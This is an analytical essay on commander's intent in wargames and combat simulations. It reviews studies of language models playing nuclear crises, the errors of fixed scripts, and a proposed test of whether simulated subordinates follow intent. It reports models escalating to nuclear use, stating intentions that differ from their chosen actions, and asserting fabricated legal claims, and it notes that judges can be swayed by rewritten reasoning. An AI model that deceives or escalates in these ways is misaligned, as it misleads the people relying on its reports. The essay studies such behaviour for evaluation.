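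This reply is strongest where people can read what the software uses. They can read the weights in a reward function, and reviewers could argue line by line over RAND's rules for a simulated Soviet leader. People can also inspect instructions and retrieved passages, and the staff in the Army wargame learned from asking for the adjudicator's reasons. However, a language model's explanation is generated text rather than a record of how it reached the answer. Consistency can also be a disadvantage, because a badly chosen rule will affect every run.

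Further training is the hardest route to inspect. A critic could read all 8,119 of SALUTE's documents, find a rule that seems unjust, and still not know whether it had influenced a particular recommendation.

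## Language models as commanders in wargames

A staff can get a plan or a point of doctrine from a language model with a single request. But a wargame commander has to make decisions every turn as an opponent reacts, and each decision should still serve the purpose set at the start. Several groups have now had language models play whole games, on one side or both.

The objectives in the model's instructions take the place of commander's intent in these games. But the model's training, the scenario and the list of permitted moves also affect what it does. Aggressive behavior alone therefore does not show that the model's objectives caused it.

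### NATO's pilot and the missing moves

On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held its first AI-enabled wargame, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases.

1. In the first, language models played a complete game without people. The story they produced was coherent, but the play had "critical procedural failures".
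2. In the second, the AI supported human players. It explained rules, helped to adjudicate and interpreted what the players intended. It taught the rules well but was less accurate at carrying them out.
3. The third phase repeated the test after the designers had put the rules into structured formats and schemas, which are templates that fix what a record must contain. The AI then followed the rules much better, and its rulings were clearer.

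The Centre gives no error counts and doesn't name the procedures that failed, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Each turn of a wargame produces an account of what happened and a new set of records, such as each unit's position, strength and supplies. A language model can easily write a coherent account while getting the records wrong or breaking the game's procedures. Suppose a model carrying out the bridge order writes that Company A found the bridge destroyed and secured the ford so that the brigade could cross. An officer would probably approve, because the account follows the purpose of the order. But if the rules let a company move only 2 km per turn, Company A could not have reached a ford 5 km away in one turn. The model might also have skipped the enemy's turn, and the account would not show it.

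A convincing purpose makes such errors harder to notice, because every event seems to have a good reason. In a conventional simulation, software keeps the records and can reject an impossible move, as AFSIM does for GenWar. NATO's templates may have helped in a similar way, since an empty field for the enemy's move shows that the move is missing. But a model could follow every rule and still stop pursuing its objective.

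### Playing Russia without an end state

That problem arose in another game in November 2025, at George Mason University's National Security Institute. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard.

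The model's instructions assigned weights to Russia's strategic priorities and to institutions such as the Ministry of Defence. They also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to weigh these factors and produce one national decision.

The model coordinated its actions well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic, but the reviewers were less sure what outcome the model was working towards. For example, it proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the UN, which seemed to serve no particular Russian aim.

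The instructions help explain this, because they specified which considerations mattered but did not define an end state. Wolfe recommends setting a clear strategic objective at the start and letting the gamemaster see it throughout, so that evaluators can compare each move with it.

The model never made a direct nuclear threat, and experts on Russia thought it too measured for the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to the tendency of such models to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. The instructions also changed some weights during play, for example by adding 0.1 to the Ministry of Defence's weight after a NATO attack, but these changes were too small to alter the model's behaviour much.

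Some of the model's moves were based on false claims. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. A gamemaster was checking for obvious errors, but both claims reached the players.

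Yet Wolfe also counts a fabricated legal framework among the model's successes, because it made the allies argue about how to respond. Other players can't always tell a deliberate bluff from a legal mistake. The instructions asked for two or three sentences of rationale, but the model tended to describe what a move achieved instead of why it chose that move over the alternatives. The exercise consisted of one game, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, so it is better evidence of these weaknesses than of the model's overall realism.

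### An objective that led to nuclear use

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, changed the objective in the game. AI players on both sides wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

| Case | Change to the game | Result |
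|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; both sides set their own aims | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| 2 | Red receives new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| 3 | Red must resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

Giving Red an explicit objective produced a war, but giving it more weapons did not. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions.

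League and Dawson ran each case only a few times and say the results are inconclusive. Suppose each case had three runs, with nuclear use in every run of the third case and none of the second. If the objective made no difference, all three nuclear games would still fall in the third case by chance one time in 20. League and Dawson also don't name the model or say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third case.

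Red's objective was also incomplete as a statement of intent. It specified an outcome but no limits, although most political leaders would assume that a border was not worth a nuclear war. A Red player that used nuclear weapons may have been following its objective literally. Tolk and colleagues had argued in 2009 that a machine must be told which outcomes to avoid as well as which to achieve.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

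League and Dawson had expected more escalation because of earlier studies, including *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models, which newer ones have since overtaken, played 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

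On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had an escalation score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every action at level 450 or above. That includes threats to destroy cities, which rank higher than a battlefield strike but don't involve firing a weapon. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

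All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline:

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached level 450 | 17% | 100% |
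| Median of its highest level per game | 175 | 900 |

Level 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, while level 900 falls between threatening cities and a final nuclear warning. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. Payne attributes the difference to time pressure, but acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

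### Separating the causes of escalation

In Payne's games, the choice of model affected how far a crisis escalated. In a scenario testing an alliance's credibility, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the same scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each result comes from a single game, but the difference is large.

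In that game, GPT-5.2 also added a limit that the scenario did not contain. It described its objective as preserving the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". Payne suggests that this restraint came from training on human ratings of the model's answers. Human officers also fill gaps in their orders, but their commander can train them and learn their habits, whereas this default apparently came from a company that had not seen the order.

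The models received some doctrine too. One state's profile specified flexible response, and the other's specified the threat of massive retaliation. Payne found that each model kept its characteristic behaviour whichever state it played, which suggests that a few words of doctrine had less influence than the choice of model. The profiles did affect the models' language. Payne quotes Gemini calling its "intuitive with bravado" style a deliberate tool, but the phrase comes from the profile of the leader Gemini was playing.

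The wording of the scenarios is another possible cause. The instructions for the alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would look like weakness. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in a scenario whose instructions to both sides included "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". A model that attacks after reading this may be following instructions. But the wording didn't fully determine the models' behavior, since Claude chose to de-escalate on one turn of the same scenario.

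Then there are the menu and the scoring. A third of the 30 options were at the nuclear levels, and the menu classed even a ceasefire proposal as a concession. The side that chose the higher level gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points won the game. If a and b are the two sides' levels and k is a constant, then, leaving aside other adjustments,

> change in A's territory = k × (a − b)

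A special rule reduced the value of threats. A threat against cities, at level 850, counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Suppose the opponent is making its maximum conventional effort, at level 100:

| Action | Level counted | Lead over the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten cities before any nuclear use | 350 | 250 |
| Use a tactical nuclear weapon | 450 | 350 |
| Threaten cities after nuclear use | 850 | 750 |

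A tactical strike therefore gained more ground than a threat and tripled the value of the next threat. The models did not see these numbers, but they saw the territory change after each turn. The rule determined who won even if they never worked it out. Payne treats GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines as support for the theory that rivals exploit restraint. The defeats are weak evidence for this theory because the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further.

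Game design may have affected the outcomes of wargames even before language models were used in them. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

The same causes could be confused in a much smaller game. Suppose a model commands Company A after the enemy has destroyed the bridge, and it sends the company to the ruins. An observer might conclude that the model ignores purpose, but there are other explanations:

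| Part of the game | How it could send Company A to the ruins |
|---|---|
| Objective | The order says to seize the bridge but not why |
| Scenario | The briefing does not mention the ford |
| Menu | The only moves are "attack the bridge", "hold" and "withdraw" |
| Scoring | Points depend on distance from the bridge |
| Model | It has the purpose, the ford and a free choice, and still goes to the bridge |

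Only the last case is good evidence about the model. League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate two of these causes. It would run one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times. The model would choose its moves either freely or from a list, and its goals would be either self-chosen or assigned. With 300 runs, each of the four combinations would get 75. The researchers would also need to keep the scoring the same, because otherwise a change in the list of moves could change the value of each move.

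Objectives may have little effect when a model repeats history. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Giving France a new objective might not have prevented the invasion. League and Dawson want to change historical scenarios a little at a time to find out when models stop reasoning from the current situation and start repeating history.

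### A tournament against people

Games between people and software can test whether an AI commander still plays well against opponents who don't share its training. The US Marine Corps scheduled one such contest, the Mindgame Tournament, for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play.

In the Mindgame tournament, military service members play against an AI built by a company called Strategy Robot. The AI uses game theory to generate courses of action and adapt them to what the human player does. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the official announcement, which says the AI "is not a scripted computer opponent". The games run on Marine Corps University's Wargaming Cloud, which players can reach from their own devices, and use Command Professional Edition,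 a detailed simulation of modern warfare. The scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

The announcement mentions a language model only in a tool for reviewing finished games. The tool uses the game's data to answer players' questions about their strengths and weaknesses. The tournament will therefore test a different kind of AI commander from those in the NATO, Livermore and King's College games.

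A win would show that the software can beat these players at the game's stated objectives. Testing whether it can follow an intent would also require scenarios in which the original task becomes pointless or impossible partway through.

### Are games without people wargames?

Some specialists think that games played only by language models are not really wargames. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat them as such. They define wargaming as a method for studying how people think under strategic conditions. Its most useful results are often the players' reasons, which emerge in discussion and debriefing. A game between models provides data about models, but people would still make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis.

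They also attribute the models' aggression to training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy concern threats and resolve, and much less has been written on accepting defeat or ending a war early. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, and they discuss their doubts in private, so a model learns from the public statements. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Red and Blue avoided war in League and Dawson's first two cases, unless their unnamed model had unusual training.

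Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players bring grudges, preferences for particular teammates and poor memories to a game. Real decision-makers have these traits too, though they might look like flaws in an experiment. A designer could write a grudge into a model's instructions or limit its memory, but would then be choosing how much the grudge mattered, which is something a human game can reveal.

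League and Dawson reply that wargames should be used to study whoever makes the decisions. They expect AI to advise commanders and perhaps to make some decisions itself, so a game without AI would misrepresent a future headquarters. Some games already include both people and AI. *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, describes a platform on which language models can play open-ended wargames or assist human players. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), the platform's developers have used such games to let intelligence officers try out AI assistants at low risk.

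This reply justifies all-model games as a way to study AI, but it doesn't address Panda and Reddie's point about human conflict. Addressing that point requires some outside check on the results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers one, reporting that AI games, tabletop exercises and political-military analysis all indicated that nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but not existential. The agreement is encouraging, but the same author drew all of these conclusions, and the experts in such exercises may have read the books on which the models trained.

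A more practical argument for all-model games is that they take less time and fewer people. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Repeating a game that size a hundred times with small changes would be impractical. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, so a staff can try a plan against many enemy responses. However, League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times only gives a more precise measure of that model's behavior, including any bias it has.

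In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse proposes running a scenario many times with AI players, then holding a few human games on the branches that matter most. He warns that models produce plausible but wrong adjudications, so an expert still has to check them. Panda and Reddie also accept models in supporting roles, such as writing scenarios, suggesting an adversary's likely responses and searching the notes afterwards.

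Using AI runs to choose the branches is riskier than using them to write the scenario, because a model's tendencies can determine which situations the human players never face. Payne's models made no concessions in 21 games. A staff that relied on those runs would have found no branch in which the enemy proposed a ceasefire, and might never have asked its human players how they would respond to one.

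## How missing purposes distort simulation results

Analysts run simulations to answer questions, such as whether a plan will work or which of two forces to buy. If the simulated units aren't given the purpose of their orders, the answer can be wrong even when the model calculates every movement and loss correctly. Units may continue a task that no longer serves its purpose, or stop when a task is complete even though its purpose hasn't been achieved. Analysts may also score the units on a stand-in for the purpose, such as enemy losses.

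### From odd behaviour to a wrong conclusion

| Fault | In the bridge order | What an analyst might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Persisting | Company A fights its way to the ruins of the bridge | The brigade cannot cross, or only at a terrible cost |
| Stopping | Company A waits at the bridge while the enemy attacks the crossing | One company is too weak to protect a crossing |
| Scoring on a stand-in | Company A gets credit for the vehicles it destroys | The force that is best at pursuit is best for river crossings |

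A simulated force that persists with a task after its purpose has gone usually takes heavier losses than a real one would, because a real commander would break off. This problem arose in CADET, where supporting attacks went on too long. The error also affects some forces more than others. A heavily armoured company may survive a pointless attack that destroys a light one, so the results will favour armour even if the light company could have gone round the enemy.

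A unit that stops after taking its objective can bias the result in either direction, depending on when the run ends. Suppose that Company A takes the bridge in 80% of runs. The brigade then gets across in 60% of those runs if the company sits idle, and in 90% if it moves to block the enemy.

| How the analyst sets up the run | Reported success |
|---|---|
| The run ends when Company A takes the bridge | 80% |
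| The run continues and Company A sits idle | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| The run continues and Company A blocks the enemy | 0.8 × 90% = 72% |

If a real company would block the enemy, 72% is the right figure. Leaving out the same purpose makes one analyst too optimistic and another too pessimistic.

A stand-in for the purpose can lead a learning agent to leave the bridge, as in the earlier reward calculation. It can also distort a study in which every unit behaves sensibly, because the analyst still has to decide what counts as success. In IFPV, for instance, a run could count as a success even if every bomber was lost. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, write that most theatre-level models grew out of a picture of war as head-on fighting to the bitter end. Yet a side can win with little fighting by manoeuvring its opponent into a hopeless position. A study that ranks plans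 by losses inflicted would place such a victory near the bottom. Davis and Howe similarly say that Britain would never have undertaken the 1982 Falklands campaign if its planners had envisioned a war of attrition.

### Did the unit do the task, and did it help?

Military staffs already have terms for this distinction. A measure of performance shows whether a unit carried out its task, and a measure of effectiveness shows whether the commander's intended result is coming about. In a 2020 paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sum up the assessment of tasks as "are we doing things right". For effectiveness, NATO's Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence asks whether the force is on schedule to reach the intended state.

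The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the American services, gives a naval example. The objective is to deter an enemy from attacking, and one desired effect is that enemy forces do not dispute control of a certain territory. The measures of performance include how much of the planned naval force has arrived and how many units are guarding the approaches to its bases. The measure of effectiveness is the number, size and location of encounters with enemy ships, submarines and aircraft. The whole fleet could therefore arrive on time and still fail to deter the enemy.

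In the bridge order, the two kinds of measure can point in opposite directions. The percentages here are invented:

| Measure | Type | Bridge destroyed, brigade uses the ford | Bridge taken early, enemy attacks the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A holds the bridge by 06:00 | Performance | No | Yes |
| Share of the brigade across by noon | Effectiveness | 90% | 30% |

According to the manual, intelligence staff in a naval headquarters typically collect the measures of effectiveness, while the current operations staff track performance. A simulation records both kinds of data, so reporting effectiveness takes little extra work. But the run has to continue after the task ends, and somebody has to define the measure. One of the manual's sample indicators for an amphibious landing is "no significant destruction of key bridges", and somebody would need to specify which bridges are key and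 how much damage is significant before a program could use it.

Measures of effectiveness can mislead too. Fewer encounters at sea might mean that the enemy is deterred, or that it has pulled its ships back to prepare an attack. The brigade might also cross safely because the enemy happened to go elsewhere. Unlike a real headquarters, an analyst using a simulation can rerun the battle without Company A's attack. If the brigade crosses in 75% of runs with the attack and 73% without it, seizing the bridge did little to achieve its purpose, however well the company performed.

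### Comparing forces under a fixed strategy

Better measures do not help if every simulated force has to follow a plan that no commander would keep. Davis and Howe argue that this was normal in defence analysis. Analysts entered the forces' movements in advance and adjusted them over repeated runs until the baseline campaign looked reasonable. To test a new weapon or an arms-control limit, they then changed the forces and ran the campaign again with the same strategy, although a real commander would have adapted it.

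This procedure tends to favour the existing force, because analysts have tuned the plan to that force. Some models did move reserves between sectors by simple rules, such as reinforcing an attack that was succeeding. Davis and Howe regard this as a marginal adjustment, because the rules could not trigger a large withdrawal or a counteroffensive.

Davis and Howe give the example of the unilateral troop reductions that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988. One study concluded that the cuts would greatly reduce the threat to central Europe. RAND's own analysis found that this was true of an attack after a short mobilisation, but that the cuts made relatively little difference if the Soviet Union took longer to prepare, because its planners could reorganise their operations around the gaps. Davis and Howe do not name the study or give figures, so the example illustrates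 their argument but is limited evidence for it.

The RAND runs described earlier, in which only the defender's plan changed, are stronger evidence. Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989), in *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, made them to find out how far NATO and the Warsaw Pact could reduce their forces before NATO's defence became unstable. They counted in equivalent divisions, each with the weapons of one American armoured division. By their estimate, defending the whole border needed about 27. In the simulations, a forward defence held at the river Weser or further east when each side had 27 or more. With 18 each, three plans gave these results:

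| Defender's plan | Result with 18 equivalent divisions on each side |
|---|---|
| Defend every sector of the border equally | Immediate breakthroughs; the attacker crosses the Rhine in about a week and is some 300 km in after about three |
| Fall back to the Weser, delaying the attacker on the way | The defence holds at the river; by day 30 the attacker has about 0.76 divisions for each of the defender's |
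| Defend the border, but move one reserve division to the threatened sector before the attack | The defender loses ground for two weeks, then holds |

A simple model in the same study helps explain the difference. Each side has 18 divisions to cover nine sectors. The defender spreads 12 divisions evenly and keeps six in reserve. The attacker keeps three in reserve, concentrates on two sectors and accepts being outnumbered three to two in the other seven.

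| In the two main sectors | Attacker | Defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 1 |
| After both sides send their reserves | 11.8 | 8.7 | 1.4 to 1 |

The attacker's advantage is largest before the reserves arrive. A delaying defence gives them time to arrive, and moving a division early reduces the initial advantage. An analyst who tried only the rigid defence could have told arms negotiators that 18 divisions were too few, when the problem was the plan.

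Davis and colleagues used generic forces, turned the air war off and called their results interim. They also describe delaying operations as notoriously difficult. The speed of the advance after a breakthrough depended largely on numbers the analysts chose. Wild, Howe and Davis (1989) report in *Simulated Central Region Conflicts at Nominal Parity and Low Force Levels* that as the forces shrank, results became more sensitive to such assumptions, especially those about intelligence, timing and mobility. This sensitivity weakens RAND's figures, but it is also a reason to doubt any study that tries only one plan.

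In 1990 Davis and Howe wrote that there was "no longer any excuse" for studies with scripted forces. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver later found that much work with TACWAR, a theatre-level model, still depended "unreasonably" on scripts, and that decision models like RAND's had disappeared from working simulations.

An outdated plan can explain at most part of the error in official forecasts of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. In September 1990 the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* considers it very likely that the early estimates assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. Partly because of the feared losses, the government approved a flanking attack with two Army corps instead, and the earlier plan was never carried out. But official forecasts were still around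 20,000 in February 1991, after the plan had changed, while the most accurate prominent forecast, from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, was fewer than 1,000 killed.

### Force X, Force Y and the ford

A fixed plan can reverse the ranking of two forces in a simulation. In a hypothetical comparison, an analyst wants to know whether Force X or Force Y is more likely to get a brigade across a river. Force X has light vehicles that handle water well, and Force Y has heavy vehicles that fight better on a road. The enemy destroys the bridge in half of the runs.

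| Force | Success if the bridge survives | Success at the ford if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 80% |
| Y | 90% | 20% |

Under a fixed script, Company A goes to the bridge whatever happens, so every run fails when the bridge is down. An adaptive commander sends the company to the ford instead.

| Force | Fixed script | Adaptive commander |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0% = 35% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 80% = 75% |
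| Y | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% |

The script makes Force Y look better by 10 percentage points, although Force X is better by 20 if commanders adapt. The script understates Force X's ability by 40 points and Force Y's by only 10, because Force X's main strength is in the situation that the script cannot handle.

Even the adaptive figures may undervalue Force X. The force is more likely to succeed at the ford than at the bridge. If the ford is just as easy while the bridge stands, a commander who knew the force well would go there from the start and succeed in 80% of runs. Davis and Howe had this kind of adaptation in mind, where a new capability changes the plan before anything has gone wrong.

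### Why more runs do not help

Chance affects every simulated battle, so analysts repeat it and average the results. If the true success rate in the model is p and the analyst makes n runs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

> √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Force X under the fixed script, p is 0.35:

| Runs | Typical sampling error | Bias from the fixed script |
|---|---|---|
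| 100 | 4.8 points | 40 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 40 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 40 points |

More runs bring the average closer to 35%, which is the wrong number, and make the wrong ranking look more certain. With 100 runs for each force, Force X would come out ahead by luck about 7% of the time, so the analyst would have some reason to hesitate. With 10,000 runs each, Force X would practically never come out ahead.

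The number of simulation runs is about to grow. The US Air Force wants WarMatrix, its planned wargaming system, to run simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time, according to Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025). At that speed, a six-hour fight for a bridge takes about two seconds, and 10,000 repetitions take six hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* explains that thousands of runs give a better picture of the likely outcomes than a single result, which could be an outlier. These are the likely outcomes in the model, and whether they are also likely in a war depends partly on how the simulated commanders behave.

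The Air Force wants to improve on earlier computer opponents, which had trouble marching a tank column down a road. Its request calls for every simulated entity to be an autonomous agent that reacts to events. But an agent that reacts quickly to a destroyed bridge can still react badly if it has no information about what the bridge was for.

People can catch some of these mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that WarMatrix was first used operationally in a two-week wargame that ended in March 2026, with more than 150 participants and human judgement central to adjudication. They played a little over six moves, each covering 24 hours. At that pace, somebody would probably question a company that stayed beside a ruined bridge, but nobody can watch 10,000 runs that closely.

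### When the gap matters little

Many studies can ignore purpose without much harm. If two tanks meet at a known range and fight for 90 seconds, the plan has little time to become outdated. Some tasks also have only one plausible purpose. A ship's crew shoots down an incoming missile to protect the ship, and if the missile falls into the sea by itself, the task and its purpose end together.

Disruptions may also be rare. If the bridge survived 95% of the time, the fixed script would lower Force X's result by only 4 points and Force Y's by 1. The ranking would still be right, because with these numbers Force Y is better whenever the bridge has more than a 75% chance of surviving. A large margin has a similar effect. Wild and colleagues found it difficult for the Warsaw Pact to do well against an equal NATO force when each side had between 27 and 45 divisions.

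Finally, an error that affects both options equally does not change the difference between them. If both forces had a 50% chance at the ford, the script would lower each result by 25 points, and Force Y would still lead by 10. An analyst comparing two radios for the same company might reasonably rely on this. It would not help a planner who needed to know whether either force was good enough, since both results would still be 25 points too low. Two forces can also follow the same script and have unequal errors, as Forces X and Y did.

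### The case for keeping the script

Adaptive commanders can also make results harder to interpret. Someone has to decide when a commander would give up on the bridge, how soon the news would arrive and whether anyone would think of the ford. If Force X wins, the reason might be its vehicles or a generous rule about fords. A fixed script removes this doubt because only the forces differ between runs.

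Decision rules can also make a simulated force do worse when it is given more capability. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) found this in a simple model in which each side calls for reinforcements according to the state of the battle. For example, a slightly stronger force might reach its threshold for calling reinforcements later, and they would then arrive too late. When Blue starts with 450 troops, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's initial strength rises from 700 to 1,800. The paper found such reversals to be widespread and showed that they can occur in larger models too. An analyst comparing two forces could easily mistake a reversal for a real difference between them.

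This is a good argument against trusting a single set of decision rules, but using a script also means assuming that no commander will respond to the loss of the bridge, which is less plausible than most rules an officer would write. Averaging many runs with small random variations in the model's inputs smooths out most of the reversals, and tying rules to a unit's mission instead of a fixed force ratio may also help. More runs do not reduce the bias from a fixed plan.

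To keep causes traceable, Davis and Winnefeld recommended making the rules for behaviour visible and easy to vary. In the river crossing, let a be the chance that the commander switches to the ford after losing the bridge. The results in percent are then

> Force X: 35 + 40a  and  Force Y: 45 + 10a

The fixed script is a = 0, and the fully adaptive commander is a = 1. Force X is better when 30a is greater than 10, which means when a is above one third. The analyst therefore only needs to judge whether real commanders would find and use the ford more than a third of the time, which doesn't require an exact model of command.

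Games with human players could inform that judgement. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, Davis (1988) wanted studies to combine such games with simulations, partly because simpler methods leave out surprise, deception and people's imperfect decisions. If officers playing Company A went to the ford in 12 games out of 20, *a* would be about 0.6. Twenty games leave a wide margin of error, roughly 0.4 to 0.8, but that whole range favours Force X.

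## Testing whether simulated subordinates follow intent

Human officers are the natural standard for simulated subordinates, but they often misread intent. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, measured how often this happened in four active-duty units: two armoured battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training-centre scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staffs had a week to write their own orders, including statements of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They believed they were practising how to write orders.

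Shattuck then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something kept the companies from completing their tasks, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the companies had finished their tasks easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described the response they expected to each report before seeing what their subordinates chose. They then judged the 32 responses, two from each of the 16 company commanders.

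| Responses | Number |
|---|---|
| Judged by the battalion commander to match the intent | 17 (53%) |
| Of these, matched only because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| Of these, substantially different, but accepted as "thinking along the right lines" | 3 |
| Left after removing both groups | 11 (34%) |

The company commanders who succeeded first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others generally didn't mention the intent. Some waited for more information or kept to their assigned mission when an event next to them threatened the whole operation. One chose to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank. Sometimes the two levels of command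 disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

The 34% is a rough figure because it is based on only 32 responses. If the responses were independent, the plausible range for the true rate would be 20% to 52%. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer gave two responses and only four battalion commanders judged them. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months. Time served had no visible effect on the results, but an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 16.

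The stricter count may also be too strict. Intent usually allows several responses, so a company commander could choose differently from the battalion commander and still follow it. The three responses that Shattuck removed as substantially different may have been acceptable for this reason. The case for counting the three coincidences is weaker, because an officer who reaches the right answer by misreading the situation will probably get the next one wrong.

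### A blocked-task test for software

Shattuck's design needs only a few changes to test a program that commands a simulated company. The following protocol is a proposal, since nobody appears to have published such a test of software:

1. Freeze the order, the map data, the program's version and anything it has stored in memory.
2. Ask the commander who wrote the order which responses to each event would be acceptable, which would not, and why. Do this before any run.
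3. Start the operation, then either block the task or let it finish early.
4. Record what the simulated units do, and any reason the program gives.
5. Have graders compare the action with the commander's answer without seeing the program's reason. Other graders then compare the reasons.
6. Repeat with different random draws, different orders and different commanders.

The commander has to answer first because a judge who sees the result can easily find a way to approve it. Writing the answer down should also make the grading more consistent. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with 378 player actions from an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. An AI judge set the minimum die roll each action needed to succeed, and the rolls stayed the same throughout. Rerunning the judge changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it adjusted a number from the rulebook,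 compared with 14% to 16% when it chose the number alone. Some reduction was predictable, and the exercise had scripted players and no military orders. Epstein also stresses that stable rulings can be wrong. If the commander's written answer is mistaken, the grading can be consistently wrong too.

Graders should see an agent's actions without its reasoning, because a good explanation can sway them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged. The rewritten reasoning raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

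Freezing a program's memory prevents it from carrying what it learned in one run into the next. The result then applies to the program with that memory, but a program in service will accumulate more. Testers can partly address this by repeating the test with different stored memories.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a related test. A panel of military operators would write instructions and document what they meant by each. The agent would interpret the instructions under ordinary conditions and under conditions manipulated by an adversary. Its score would depend on how close its interpretation was to the operators' documented meaning, from 0.0 for complete divergence to 1.0 for perfect agreement. The manipulated conditions would be a useful addition to the blocked-task test. But an agent can interpret an order correctly and still act badly when the plan fails, and a measure of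 distance may miss small differences that matter, such as the change from "so that the brigade can cross" to "and cross".

### The bridge order and its controls

For the bridge order, the commander's prior answers might look like this:

| Event | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge destroyed, ford 5 km north | Report, send a patrol to the ford and start moving the company | Go to the ruins; stop without reporting |
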